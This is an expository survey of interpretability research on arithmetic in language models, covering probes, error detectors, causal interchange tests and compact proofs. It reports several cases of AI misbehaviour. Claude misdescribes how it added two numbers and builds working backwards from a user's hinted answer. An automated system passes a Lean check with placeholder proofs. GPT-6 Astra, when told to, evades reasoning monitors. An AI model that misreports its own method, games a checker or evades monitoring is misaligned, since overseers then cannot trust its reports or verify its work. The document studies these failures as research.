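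State-of-the-world understanding means connecting concepts into facts and keeping track of changes. The main evidence for it is a network that learned Othello from lists of moves, like the one Lee and colleagues probed. The network predicted legal moves even in games with openings left out of its training data, and when researchers edited its internal representation of the board, its predictions changed to match. Towards the end of a game it seemed to rely less on this representation, perhaps because simpler heuristics were enough.

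Principled understanding connects many facts under one rule, as the clock network does. Beckmann and Queloz argue that this network meets philosophers' main conditions for explanatory understanding because it relies on true geometric facts, replaces many memorised sums with one compact circuit, and generalises to sums outside its training data. They don't count a circuit that only completes repeated patterns in a text as having principled understanding, because it doesn't connect any facts.

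They are right that the network did more than memorise, but "the principle of modular addition" is too broad a description of what it learned. Its weights work only for modulus 113, whereas a person who understands clock arithmetic can switch from a 12-hour clock to a 24-hour one. The conditions also don't require a method that people would recognise, since a pizza network would meet them about as well as a clock network.

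Beckmann and Queloz allow for part of this by distinguishing crystallised understanding, which is fixed during training, from fluid understanding, the ability to find a new principle while solving a problem. They saw little fluid understanding in the language models of the time, mainly because those models did poorly on the ARC-AGI puzzles, where the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. Newer models do much better on these puzzles, but we can't tell from a score how a model finds the rules.

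Beckmann and Queloz describe a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from memorised text and shallow shortcuts to general circuits, that run in parallel with little central control. They don't claim that models usually work by general principles. In work they cite by Merullo and colleagues, removing weights that matter only for particular inputs suppressed word-for-word recitation but largely preserved logical reasoning. By contrast, heads that carry world knowledge can interfere with Kim and colleagues' syllogism circuit.

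They conclude that a model's success, however broad, can't show whether a few general mechanisms or many heuristics produced it, and that this undermines trust. That follows if we test only the model's behaviour. But heuristics are hard to distinguish from general mechanisms, because a neuron that responds only to sums ending in 5 can also be part of a general code for the last digit. Only intervening on the model's computation of a particular answer can show which mechanism produced it.

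### Who can read the mechanism

In *Automation Without Understanding*, an essay on public funding for mathematics in the United States, the mathematician Jun-Yong Park (2026) draws a different lesson from the clock network. Park stresses that researchers could decode the network only because they recognised Fourier structure. People without that mathematics would have found nothing they could read in the weights.

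The history of these small networks supports Park's point about the people who study them. The mechanism that researchers report depends partly on the mathematics they bring. They needed discrete logarithms to find the clock in networks that multiply, and a different piece of group theory to find the coset neurons. Park's point isn't a reply to Beckmann and Queloz, and it doesn't refute them. A network can implement a principle that nobody is able to read, just as planets followed ellipses before anyone could describe one.

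Park accepts that machines now do genuine mathematics. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and nine mathematicians verified the argument. "A proof is a product. Understanding is a capacity," Park writes, meaning the capacity to interpret, test, extend and challenge a result. He locates this capacity in people and the institutions that train them, which is close to the communal view of rules. The clock network understands nothing by this standard, because it can only add. Experiments could investigate whether a larger model has this capacity, for example by giving it a flawed proof to repair, but Park doesn't test any model.

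He does describe how an automated check can fail when nobody understands what it is checking. One team had an automated system translate the Erdős result into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs. Lean's libraries lacked the number theory the proof needed, so the system filled the gap with placeholders. The computer accepted them, although they proved nothing.

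## Checking a single answer from the inside

A proof checker such as Lean checks a finished argument, regardless of how anyone arrived at it. The standard of reasons requires a model's explanation to match how the model reached its answer, so researchers can test a single answer against it only if they know something about the computation that produced the answer. Looking inside the model for signs that an answer is wrong is a separate problem, and it has turned out to be easier to measure.

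### How Claude explained 36 + 59

Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got there, Claude replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens to get 9. But the circuit they had traced combines a rough estimate of the sum with a memorised last digit, and has no carrying step. They also traced how Claude produced 95 in this conversation and found the same features as when it was given the sum alone, so the conversational wording hadn't led it to use the school method.

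Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, suggests that Claude's explanations of its arithmetic can differ from the method it used because it learns to explain and to calculate separately. It learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people have written, and to do arithmetic through whatever weight changes produce correct answers. Training can favour an explanation that includes a carry because it resembles those in textbooks, regardless of what the model computed at the "=".

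The false explanation also describes a better method than the one Claude actually used, since carrying works for numbers of any length. Someone who checked the explanation would find every step valid, and might then expect Claude to add ten-digit numbers just as reliably without writing out the steps.

This explanation came after the answer, so it can't have helped to produce it. Working written before the answer can help, because the model reads its own earlier tokens, but it doesn't always. In one problem that Anthropic's researchers traced, Claude needed the square root of 0.64. It wrote down the square root of 64 as a step, and the trace contained that step. In another problem, Claude needed to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. It can't work out that cosine directly, and the user had said in the prompt that they got 4. The trace showed Claude working backwards from 4 and 5 to get 0.8,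 which it then presented as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude changed its working to arrive at the new one. In the square root problem, it got 8 for the square root of 64 whatever answer they suggested.

Changing the hint is a good test partly because it doesn't depend on the trace. According to Anthropic, a trace takes a few hours of human work to understand, even for a short prompt. Traces are also incomplete, so the absence of a step is weaker evidence than its presence.

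The written reasoning of current models is still useful evidence, but it can't be the only evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship model, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, although the findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring.

### Arithmetic during another task

A model can also calculate while writing about something else. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a crookedly hung painting while concentrating on evaluating 3² − 2.

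To see what happened inside, they used a tool they call the Jacobian lens. It refines the early scoring that Baeumel and colleagues applied to GPT-NeoX, which treats an intermediate state as if the remaining layers would leave it unchanged. The lens first estimates what those layers do on average:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The fraction measures how much a small change to the state at layer ℓ and token t changes the final state at token t′, which is the same token or a later one. The average runs over token positions in 1,000 texts. Multiplying a state by J_ℓ and then scoring the result gives a ranked list of words that such a state tends to make the model write, immediately or later.

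Halfway through the word "crookedly", the lens's top words were "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven", and in the last layers the next piece of "crookedly". The copied sentence itself showed no sign of the calculation. Over many trials with different expressions, the right value reached the top of the list in a substantial share of cases when the prompt included an instruction to think about the expression, and almost never when it didn't. An instruction to ignore the expression reduced the rate, but not to zero.

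If Claude later explained that it had squared 3 and taken away 2, this reading would support the explanation, because both results appear in the right order. It wouldn't show how the model got from 9 to 7. Like a probe's reading, it establishes representation only in the weaker sense on its own. Swapping directions provides the evidence that they affect what a model reports. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of a sport, the lens showed "soccer", and exchanging the soccer direction for the rugby direction made the model answer "rugby".

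The researchers also split the model's representation of various concepts into a part along the lens directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation. Yet swapping that part for another concept's brought the new concept into the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. This suggests that most of what goes on in the model isn't in a form it can readily put into words.

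That may be a second reason Claude misdescribed its addition. If its features for "sum near 92" and "ends in 5" lie mostly outside the reportable part, it couldn't have described them accurately even if its training had rewarded accuracy. This is a guess, since the sum and the copying task involved different models. The lens would also be poorly suited to testing this guess, because its basic form finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and "sum near 92" doesn't.

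### A carry that the model rounds down

Even a faithful explanation can lead to a wrong answer, so researchers also look for internal signs of error. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how one kind of error arises. The study tested Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, on 10,000 problems, each a sum of three ten-digit numbers. Qwen3 writes its answer one digit at a time from the left, so it has to work out the carries in advance.

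On their account, the model estimates this carry as a continuous quantity, the carry potential, and rounds it down to a whole number. The potential for a column is

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1,000 + …

where r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. For 123 + 392 + 136, it works like this:

1. The hundreds add up to 1 + 3 + 1 = 5, the tens to 2 + 9 + 3 = 14 and the units to 3 + 2 + 6 = 11.
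2. The hundreds column receives a potential of 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounded down, this is a carry of 1, so the model writes 5 + 1 = 6.
3. The tens column receives 1.1, also a carry of 1. The total is 14 + 1 = 15, so the model writes 5.
4. The units column receives nothing, and the model writes the last digit of 11. The answer is 651.

The formula is exact. The last two digits of the three numbers give 23 + 92 + 36 = 151, and 1.51 is this total divided by 100. A model that computed the potential exactly would always get the carry right.

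Wen and colleagues propose that the model's estimate of the potential is noisy, so errors should cluster where the potential is near a whole number. With a potential of 1.51, the estimate would have to be wrong by about half a unit to change the carry. If 392 is replaced with 343, the numbers formed by the last two digits add up to 102, so the potential is 1.02. An estimate of 0.99 would then round down to 0, and the model would write 502 instead of 602.

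If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the chance of a wrong carry is

Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where δ is the part of the potential after the decimal point and Q(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds x. The first term covers carries that come out too low and the second those that come out too high. Fitting this curve to Qwen3's errors gave a σ of about 0.05. With noise of that size, the chance of error is 50% at exactly 1, 34% at 1.02, 2% at 1.10 and practically zero at 1.51.

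The model's error rate rose steeply near whole numbers and fell to a minimum halfway between them, and a fitted curve explained 80% of the variation. The fit includes only digits that were off by one and excludes ranges of potential with few examples.

A model with no continuous carry could produce much the same pattern, though, if it looked only at the next column and guessed the carry into that column. When the next column adds up to 9, the guess determines whether that column produces a carry, and with three numbers the potential must then lie between 0.9 and 1.2. This model's mistakes would therefore also occur near whole numbers.

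A map of the model's final-layer states is better evidence for a continuous quantity. The states form ten clusters, one for each output digit, and within each cluster they separate by carry. States with the same column sum form a path through neighbouring clusters. For a column sum of 5, the path runs from 5 with no carry to 6 with a carry of 1 and 7 with a carry of 2. The potential rises smoothly along this path, and the states that produce wrong digits mostly lie in the gaps between clusters.

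Wen and colleagues also pushed states along one of these threads, from "4 with a carry of 1" towards "5 with a carry of 2" or back. States that had led to errors switched digits after pushes of about 0.1 and 0.3, while states well inside a cluster needed about 0.5. They conclude that the direction represents the carry. But in the last layer the same direction leads from the answer 4 to the answer 5, so a push along it should change the digit whether or not the direction represents the carry. A push in an earlier layer, before the model has computed the digit, would test their conclusion better.

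These errors differ from GPT-J's, which were usually off by 10 and not particularly related to carrying. GPT-J produces a two-digit sum as a single token, while Qwen3 has to determine whether there is a carry before producing each digit, so the two models can go wrong in different ways.

### Checking a digit against its carry

If the account is right, an internal check can catch some of these errors. Wen and colleagues trained one probe to read the last digit of the column sum from the final state, and another to estimate the carry potential. The check accepts a digit if it equals the column sum plus a carry consistent with the estimate, ignoring tens. Otherwise, it replaces the digit with one calculated from the two probes' outputs.

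In the first example, the probes should read about 5 and 1.51. With a tolerance of 0.1, the potential lies between 1.41 and 1.61, so the carry must be 1 and the only acceptable digit is 6. If the estimate in the second example is 0.97, the range is 0.87 to 1.07, so the carry could be 0 or 1 and both 5 and 6 pass. The tolerance makes the check least useful where errors are most common, but without it the check overwrites many correct digits.

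The table gives percentages for the check and two other ways of correcting the model. "Steering" pushes the internal state towards a corrected answer, and "replacement" outputs the digit that a probe for the right answer predicts.

| Method | Digits correct | Errors corrected | Correct digits preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 86.26 | – | – |
| Steering | 88.27 | 30.58 | 96.97 |
| Replacement | 89.13 | 31.73 | 97.65 |
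| Consistency check, no tolerance | 87.27 | 44.39 | 94.07 |
| Consistency check, tolerance 0.1 | 89.56 | 30.46 | 98.13 |

The check raises accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, about a quarter of the gap between the model and perfect accuracy. These are accuracies per digit, and a long sum needs every digit to be right. Replacement does almost as well without using the carry, although Wen and colleagues think the improvement confirms their account. The comparison is stronger evidence that a probe can often find the right digit in a state that leads the model to a wrong one. Probes also did this when models compared numbers in different notations.

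A further experiment suggests that the carry causes more of the errors than the column sum. When the researchers supplied the true carry and used the probe only for the column sum, 96.0% of digits were right. When they supplied the true column sum and used the probe only for the carry, 90.5% were right.

A digit that passes the check agrees with the column sum and carry read from the same state, but all three can be wrong. If the estimate in the second example were 0.85, the only possible carry would be 0, and the wrong digit 5 would pass.

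### Probes that predict errors

It is possible to detect a model's error without knowing how it arises. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, studied Gemma 2 2B on sums of two three-digit numbers. They read the model's internal state at the "=", just before it writes the answer's first digit, where most of its errors occur. They trained one probe to predict the digit the model was about to write and another to predict the correct digit. In the last layers, both probes were right more than 90% of the time, even though the model was wrong on half of the 800 sums.

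The second probe might have learned to add the operands itself. Sun and colleagues tested this by probing layer 5, where they could already read the operands' digits with 88% to 100% accuracy. Probes for the answer did poorly in early layers and well only in late ones, so having the operands wasn't enough to produce the answer. They cautiously conclude that the late states contain partial and noisy information about the right answer, which the probe refines. That seems fair, because 560 training sums are very few to learn addition from.

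The simplest error detector flags an error when the two probes disagree. Others learn to predict errors directly. Most of the detectors were right more than 90% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Detectors trained on bare sums were still around 85% accurate when applied, without further training, to word problems in which Gemma wrote each step as an equation. This is good transfer, although every step in the new problems was also an addition in the same format.

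On Qwen3, a probe that Wen and colleagues trained to tell right digits from wrong ones reached only 82.4%. Their map suggests that this is because the model has no separate signal for errors. A state that leads to an error seems to differ only in degree from one that narrowly avoids it, so the probe would be detecting how close the state is to a boundary.

These accuracies come from sets in which about half the answers were wrong, and a detector's flags are much less reliable when errors are rare. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 10,000 sums, and a detector correctly classifies 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. The detector catches 90 of the errors but also flags 990 correct answers, so only one flagged answer in 12 is wrong.

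Sun and colleagues also used a detector to prompt corrections. Over 685 steps from the word problems, it flagged 178 wrong results and 22 right ones. If about half of the steps were wrong, as in their balanced set, it missed nearly half of the errors, partly because it had learned only about the hundreds digit. For each flagged step, they told the model that the step looked suspicious and had it try again. Gemma corrected at most 11.8% of the flagged errors (21 steps), and with most wordings it kept all 22 right answers. In the other study, repeating the request corrected only 0.08% of Qwen3's errors. Models evidently can't always fix a mistake using the information that a probe uses to detect it.

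If the detector doesn't flag an answer, a user can conclude only that the model's internal state resembles states that preceded a correct first digit, so a model that had memorised its sums would also pass.

### Classifying steps by their computational graph

Tracing might do better, because it records how a result came about. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, adapted tracing to Llama 3.1 8B. For each step of the model's written reasoning, they built a graph of features like the one for Claude's addition. They summarised each graph in numbers, such as how many features were active, how strongly they were active, which layers they were in and how densely they were connected. They trained a classifier made of many small decision trees to predict from these numbers whether the step was right.

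The researchers tested the method on logical expressions built from true and false, on arithmetic with several operations, and on school word problems. A program labelled the steps in the first two sets. A larger language model labelled the steps in the word problems, and the researchers checked a substantial part of its labels by hand. The first three columns give the AUROC as a percentage, where guessing would score 50. The last column gives the share of correct steps that the graph classifier flags when it is set to catch 95% of errors.

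| Task | Graph classifier | Best other method | Neural network probe | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical expressions | 75.9 | 58.8 | 53.6 | 79.2 |
| Arithmetic | 92.5 | 76.5 | 54.4 | 37.1 |
| Word problems | 70.2 | 62.6 | 56.0 | 79.6 |

The graph classifier beat every other method on all three tasks, but it raises too many false alarms to be a practical check. Only 0.2% of the logical steps were wrong. In 10,000 such steps, the classifier would catch 19 of the 20 errors but also flag about 7,900 correct steps. Zhao and colleagues say the method requires too much computing for routine use and present it as a research instrument.

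Simple probes did little better than chance here, although they worked well on Gemma. One likely reason is that Zhao and colleagues averaged the state over the whole step, or took it from the step's last token, while Sun and colleagues read it at the "=", just before the result. The errors also differ, since a step such as 7 * 14 = 98 can be correct multiplication but the wrong step to take next.

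Transfer between tasks was also much weaker than on Gemma. These are the AUROC figures for classifiers trained on one task and tested on another:

| Trained on | Logical expressions | Arithmetic | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical expressions | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| Arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| Word problems | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| All three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |

In two of the transfers between tasks, the classifier did worse than guessing. A classifier trained on all three tasks nearly matched those trained on a single task for arithmetic and word problems, but scored more than 10 points lower on logical expressions. A classifier trained on known kinds of problem is therefore of little use for catching errors on a new kind.

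Zhao and colleagues describe what the classifier detects as a structural fingerprint of error, but their ablations suggest that how the graph is connected plays a small part. On arithmetic, leaving out the measures of connectivity lowered the AUROC from 92.5 to 90.9, while leaving out the strength and influence of individual features lowered it to 88.3. They also found that wrong steps mostly fall within the range of correct ones, and that some correct steps occupy a region where no wrong ones appear. A step in that region is probably right, but the method behind it may not be valid, because the training labels record only whether a step was correct, and a lucky shortcut to the right result would count as correct too.

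One advantage of the graphs over probes is that they indicate what to change. When asked to evaluate (7*((5+9)+7)), Llama correctly found that 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 to get 98, and ended with 105. The classifier flagged the second step, and the graph showed an unusually active feature for multiplication in the last layer. When the researchers set that feature to zero, the model instead added 7 to 14 and multiplied 21 by 7 to get 147, the right answer. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that had been too weak.

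Both repairs show that the features influenced the errors, but not that the model now respects brackets. Suppressing multiplication would also make the model less likely to multiply when that is the right next step, as in (7 * 5) + 9.

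## Checking a whole procedure: causal tests and proofs

Error detectors judge one answer or one step at a time. To rely on a model for sums that nobody has checked, a user needs to know that its procedure is sound, or at least how often it can fail. Researchers test procedures by swapping internal states between inputs, and in small networks they have also used the weights to prove limits on failure.

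### Exchanging an intermediate sum

Causal abstraction is the theory behind the interchange interventions in earlier sections. Under this theory, a network implements an algorithm if swapping the parts of its state that match the algorithm's variables has the same effect on the network's output as swapping the variables has on the algorithm's output.

Suppose a network adds three digits, a + b + c, and the hypothesis is that it first computes s = a + b and then s + c. One test would go as follows:

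1. Run the network on 2 + 3 + 4, where s is 5 and the answer is 9.
2. Run it on 6 + 1 + 5, where s is 7 and the answer is 12.
3. Repeat the first run, but replace the part of the state that supposedly holds s with the same part from the second run.
4. Check whether the network answers 7 + 4 = 11.

Other hypotheses about the same part of the state predict other answers:

| What the exchanged part holds | Predicted answer |
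|---|---|
| a + b | 7 + 4 = 11 |
| b + c | 2 + 6 = 8 |
| a alone | 6 + 3 + 4 = 13 |
| The final answer | 12 |
| Nothing the network uses | 9 |

Interchange accuracy, the share of swaps that give the predicted answer, means little without a baseline. Two random problems of this kind have the same a + b 6.7% of the time, and in those cases the algorithm predicts that the swap won't change the answer. Swapping a part of the state that has no effect on the answer would therefore score 6.7% in a network that adds perfectly. On a task with only two possible answers, it could score 50% or more.

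Even a perfect score leaves open how the network computes s. A clock, a pizza or a memorised table could each supply the 7.

### A price check in Alpaca

*Interpretability at Scale* applied this kind of test to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion weights. The prompt gave a price range and an amount, all below 10 dollars, and Alpaca had to say yes only if the amount was within the range. It was right 85% of the time. The researchers wrote four algorithms that would solve the task perfectly and searched Alpaca for the variables of each.

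The most natural procedure checks whether the amount is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper limit, then says yes if both hold. Take an amount of 9.50 with a range of 1.30 to 8.55, and an amount of 2.00 with a range of 3.00 to 8.00. The answer to both is no. But if we copy the result of the upper-limit check from the second problem into the first, both checks succeed and the first answer should change to yes.

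The table shows the best interchange accuracy for each algorithm and the approximate accuracy expected from random directions. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the search's improvement over random directions as a fraction of the largest possible improvement.

| Variables in the algorithm | Best score | Baseline | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower check only | 0.90 | 0.50 | 80% |
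| Lower and upper checks | 0.86 | 0.50 | 72% |
| Midpoint of the range | 0.70 | 0.60 | 25% |
| The range as a single unit | 0.72 | 0.60 | 30% |

The two algorithms based on checks do clearly better than the others, and the raw scores understate the difference. The first is a less detailed version of the second, so the two are compatible. Both treat each check as a single step, so the results don't show how Alpaca compares 9.50 with 8.55.

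Several further tests make it less likely that the search had only fitted its training examples. Directions learned with the range 5.49 to 8.49 worked equally well with 2.51 to 5.51. The best score for the two checks fell only from 0.86 to 0.83 when irrelevant text came before the question, or when the answers were "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No". On problems that Alpaca got wrong, the best score was still 0.71, and the scores rose and fell at similar places in the network, so the model may have used the same checks and narrowly missed the right answer.

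Later researchers used the same family of methods to find the sum behind Llama's answers about months, and causal subspaces in Gemma4-12B.

### When any algorithm fits

All these searches matched the network's internal state to an algorithm's variables using only rotations or other linear maps. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this limit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without it, under fairly mild assumptions, any network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm for that task.

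The network that adds three digits shows how this can happen. Suppose every input produces a different internal state, so that each state identifies its input. A sufficiently complicated map can then work like a lookup table. It finds the a, b and c that belong to a state, writes a + b in one slot and puts everything else in another. After a swap, the slots hold s = 7 together with the rest of 2 + 3 + 4, a combination that no real input produces. The map can translate this combination into any state from which the network outputs 11. The map has then done the addition, and the network only had to provide a distinct state for every input and at least one state that leads to each answer.

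The theorem shows only that such a map exists, but Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using reversible neural networks. One task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm records the order in which the two names appear and uses it to pick the name. They tested this algorithm on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights.

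Only the larger models learned the task. Yet models with random weights, which can't do the task, reached 100% interchange accuracy at every size. The 410-million-weight model began to succeed after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map scored nearly 100% throughout training. A linear map scored nearly 100% only once training was complete.

This is a serious objection to treating interchange accuracy as proof by itself. Flexible probes have the same problem, because they can compute a quantity that the network never computes. Changing the network's output doesn't solve it if the tool that makes the change is powerful enough to determine the output itself.

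### Limits on the mapping

Sutter and colleagues accept that their theorem no longer applies if only linear maps are allowed, but they point out that this restriction assumes networks store variables linearly. A linear search will miss a variable that is stored nonlinearly, and a search flexible enough to find it might find any variable, whether or not the network uses it.

The assumption of linearity seems reasonable for numbers. Sutter and colleagues cite the helix as evidence of non-linear encoding, but each circle of a helix lies in a plane, and a rotation can isolate that plane so that all of it can be swapped at once. Linear maps can still be too flexible. In Grant and colleagues' counting networks, allowing any reversible linear map instead of only rotations made a one-counter explanation and a two-counter explanation fit about equally well.

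Tests on new inputs are another safeguard, provided the inputs differ from the training data in the right way. The flexible maps did well on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary test set didn't expose them. Their accuracy dropped sharply when the test used names absent from their training. *Interpretability at Scale* reports a similar result for a randomly initialised network the size of Alpaca. The search scored up to 69%, close to the 66% from always giving the most common answer, and the score fell to 0% when the researchers changed the prompts or the random weights.

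For the three-digit network, this suggests training the map without any problem in which a + b is 7, then testing swaps that bring in a 7. A map that has learned a table will have no entry for 7. Feucht and colleagues' swaps between sums and months are an even harder test, because they move a value into a different kind of question. These tests do not provide a principled rule for how complicated a map may be. Sutter and colleagues say the choice must be made case by case, and they could not formally justify their own inclination towards linear maps in the Pythia experiment.

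### How many swaps a claim needs

Interchange accuracy is also an estimate from a limited number of trials. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, worked out how many trials a claim about a mechanism needs. If α is the accepted risk of certifying a false claim, the average number of trials is at least

log(1/α) / D*

where D* measures how much one trial, on average, distinguishes the actual network from the most similar network for which the claim is false. If no available experiment can tell these two networks apart, D* is zero and no number of trials is enough. This is the situation of anyone who tests only the outputs of two networks that compute the same function in different ways.

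For the claim that a fixed set of parts passes more than 90% of swaps, D* depends on the true success rate. With α = 0.05, the formula gives a minimum of about 82 swaps if the true rate is 97%, but about 5,200 if it is 91%. A true claim can therefore take a very large number of swaps to confirm when the true rate is close to the threshold.

He and colleagues applied this to circuits, looking for the smallest set of parts that carries the relevant variable when exchanged. They trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a binary sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 were 100% accurate, but ten needed two hidden units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. They also registered in advance 223 claims about circuits and a refusal mechanism in seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion weights, and certified 220 of them. In 89% of cases, the number of parts needed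 was within the range they had predicted.

These certificates account for sampling error, which much earlier work left vague. They establish that certain parts of the network carry a variable on the kind of prompt tested. More of the same swaps won't show whether the rest of the network then uses that variable in a valid method.

### Proving accuracy from the mechanism

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used proof instead of sampling. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each had one attention head and no feed-forward part, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

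The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number 1 smaller. Given 7, 20, 21 and 3, a network puts about 77% of its attention on 21 and nearly all the rest on 20, so 21 gets the highest score.

A proof here consists of a program that calculates a number from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that this number can never exceed the network's true accuracy. The simplest program runs the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs and counts the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, but longer lists or larger numbers require far more computation.

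Knowing the mechanism allows a shorter proof. Because attention takes a weighted average, a mixture of 7 and 20 can't interfere with the right answer more than the worse of the two would alone. For the list above, it is enough to check lists that keep 21 as the largest number and 3 as the last, and that contain at most one other value, either 7 or 20. If the network outputs 21 on all of these, it must also output 21 on the original list. A still shorter proof groups the smaller numbers and assumes the worst case for each group.

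| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved | Quantities left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Assume the worst for groups of small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |

The last column estimates how many separate quantities one would have to measure to describe the network's behaviour, given what the proof assumes about its structure. Shorter proofs leave fewer quantities to measure but usually guarantee less. The third proof adds the errors of two parts of the network. A crude calculation assumes the worst input for each part, even when the two inputs can't occur together, and would guarantee only 34.9%, so the proof uses a better way of combining the worst cases.

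*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses this trade-off to grade explanations, measuring accuracy by the tightness of the guarantee and simplicity by the length of the proof. Gross and colleagues found some support for this approach, since proofs of a given type gave stronger guarantees for networks that better fitted the researchers' simplified description of attention.

The main obstacle to a proof is noise, the small irregularities in the network's weight matrices. They don't matter in practice, apparently because they mostly fail to reinforce one another, but a proof has to rule out the possibility that they do. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and added up the worst cases, the possible error came out orders of magnitude larger than the real one, making the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why noise stays harmless.

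### Modular addition and larger models

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, extended the approach to the feed-forward part of pizza networks trained on addition modulo 59. Earlier researchers had checked what this part computes by running it on every input. Yip and colleagues explain it as numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, and the total approximates

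∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c))

where φ runs once around the circle and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The result is the clock's familiar score for the answer c.

For the four frequencies of their main network, the actual error of this approximation was 3% to 5% of the integral's average size. The bounds they could prove without running every input were 48% to 70%. A bound below 100% gives some information about the network, but these are far larger than the actual error, and they apply to one component's output, not to the accuracy of the whole network.

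The attempt also showed that each neuron carries a weaker wave at twice its main frequency, which the pizza account had left out. This wave strengthens the right answer when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, where the pizza method is weakest. The full scores therefore fit the clock formula better than the pizza formula (R² of 0.98 against 0.86), although the main computation still uses the pizza method.

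Proofs can also help compare competing explanations of the same small network. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), the more detailed explanation in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* gave a tighter guarantee with a proof of the same length.

In all these cases, people had to write a new proof for each type of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes a way to automate this with a crosscoder, which learns one set of features to describe a model's states at many layers. The proof shows that the error after each layer is at most K times the error before it, plus whatever the features fail to explain in that layer. If K is 2 and each layer adds 0.1, the upper limit on the error grows from 0.1 after the first layer to 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5 after the next three. On small language models, including one with 33 million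 weights that writes children's stories, the method gave meaningful limits for individual feed-forward layers but not for a whole model.

Automatic verifiers have a similar problem. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses one to find circuits that provably keep their behaviour over a continuous range of inputs, but acknowledges that such tools remain limited for state-of-the-art models. Barez and colleagues see a clear gap between explaining a mechanism and guaranteeing safe behaviour, partly because a complex behaviour can involve interactions across a long generated text.

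### Building in what is known

Researchers can also build a known mechanism into a network instead of searching for an unknown one. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns readable programs into transformer weights. The compiler is mainly meant for testing interpretability methods on networks whose workings are known.

For example, a researcher could write a program that adds a and b before c, compile it, and run an interchange search on the result. The search should find a + b but not b + c, so compiled networks are a good test for the problem that Sutter and colleagues raised. A search method should pass this test, but passing isn't enough to show that it works on trained networks, because compiled weights lack much of the noise and redundancy of trained ones. *Tracr* acknowledges that nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way.

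*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* describes FoNE, an ICLR 2026 method that fixes only the form of the numbers. FoNE writes a whole number into a single token as sines and cosines whose periods are powers of ten. Each sine and cosine pair traces a circle, like those in the helix that researchers found in GPT-J. When the model predicts a number, its final state can be read directly as waves. FoNE builds on the waves that Zhou and colleagues found in pretrained embeddings, but the model does not have to learn them.

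Such a code suits addition, which only requires adding the angles on each circle. Multiplication is much more sensitive to small errors. On the circle of period 1,000, mistaking b for b + 1 changes the angle for a + b by 0.36°, but it changes the angle for a × b by 180° if a is 500. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* proposes requirements for a number code and judges FoNE unsuitable by them.

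Knowing how a model encodes numbers isn't enough to know what it does with them. Barman and colleagues gave models a wave-based code for numbers, but the models still got most sums wrong once the numbers were three or four digits longer than those in training.

### Checking only the output

Checking whether a particular answer is right requires none of this work. A calculator can check 36 + 59, and Lean can verify a theorem if someone states it correctly and supplies a complete formal proof. Neither check depends on the model's size or requires access to its weights.

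In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that results without a formal proof could contain errors. No method for examining a model's internal states works on mathematics nearly this difficult.

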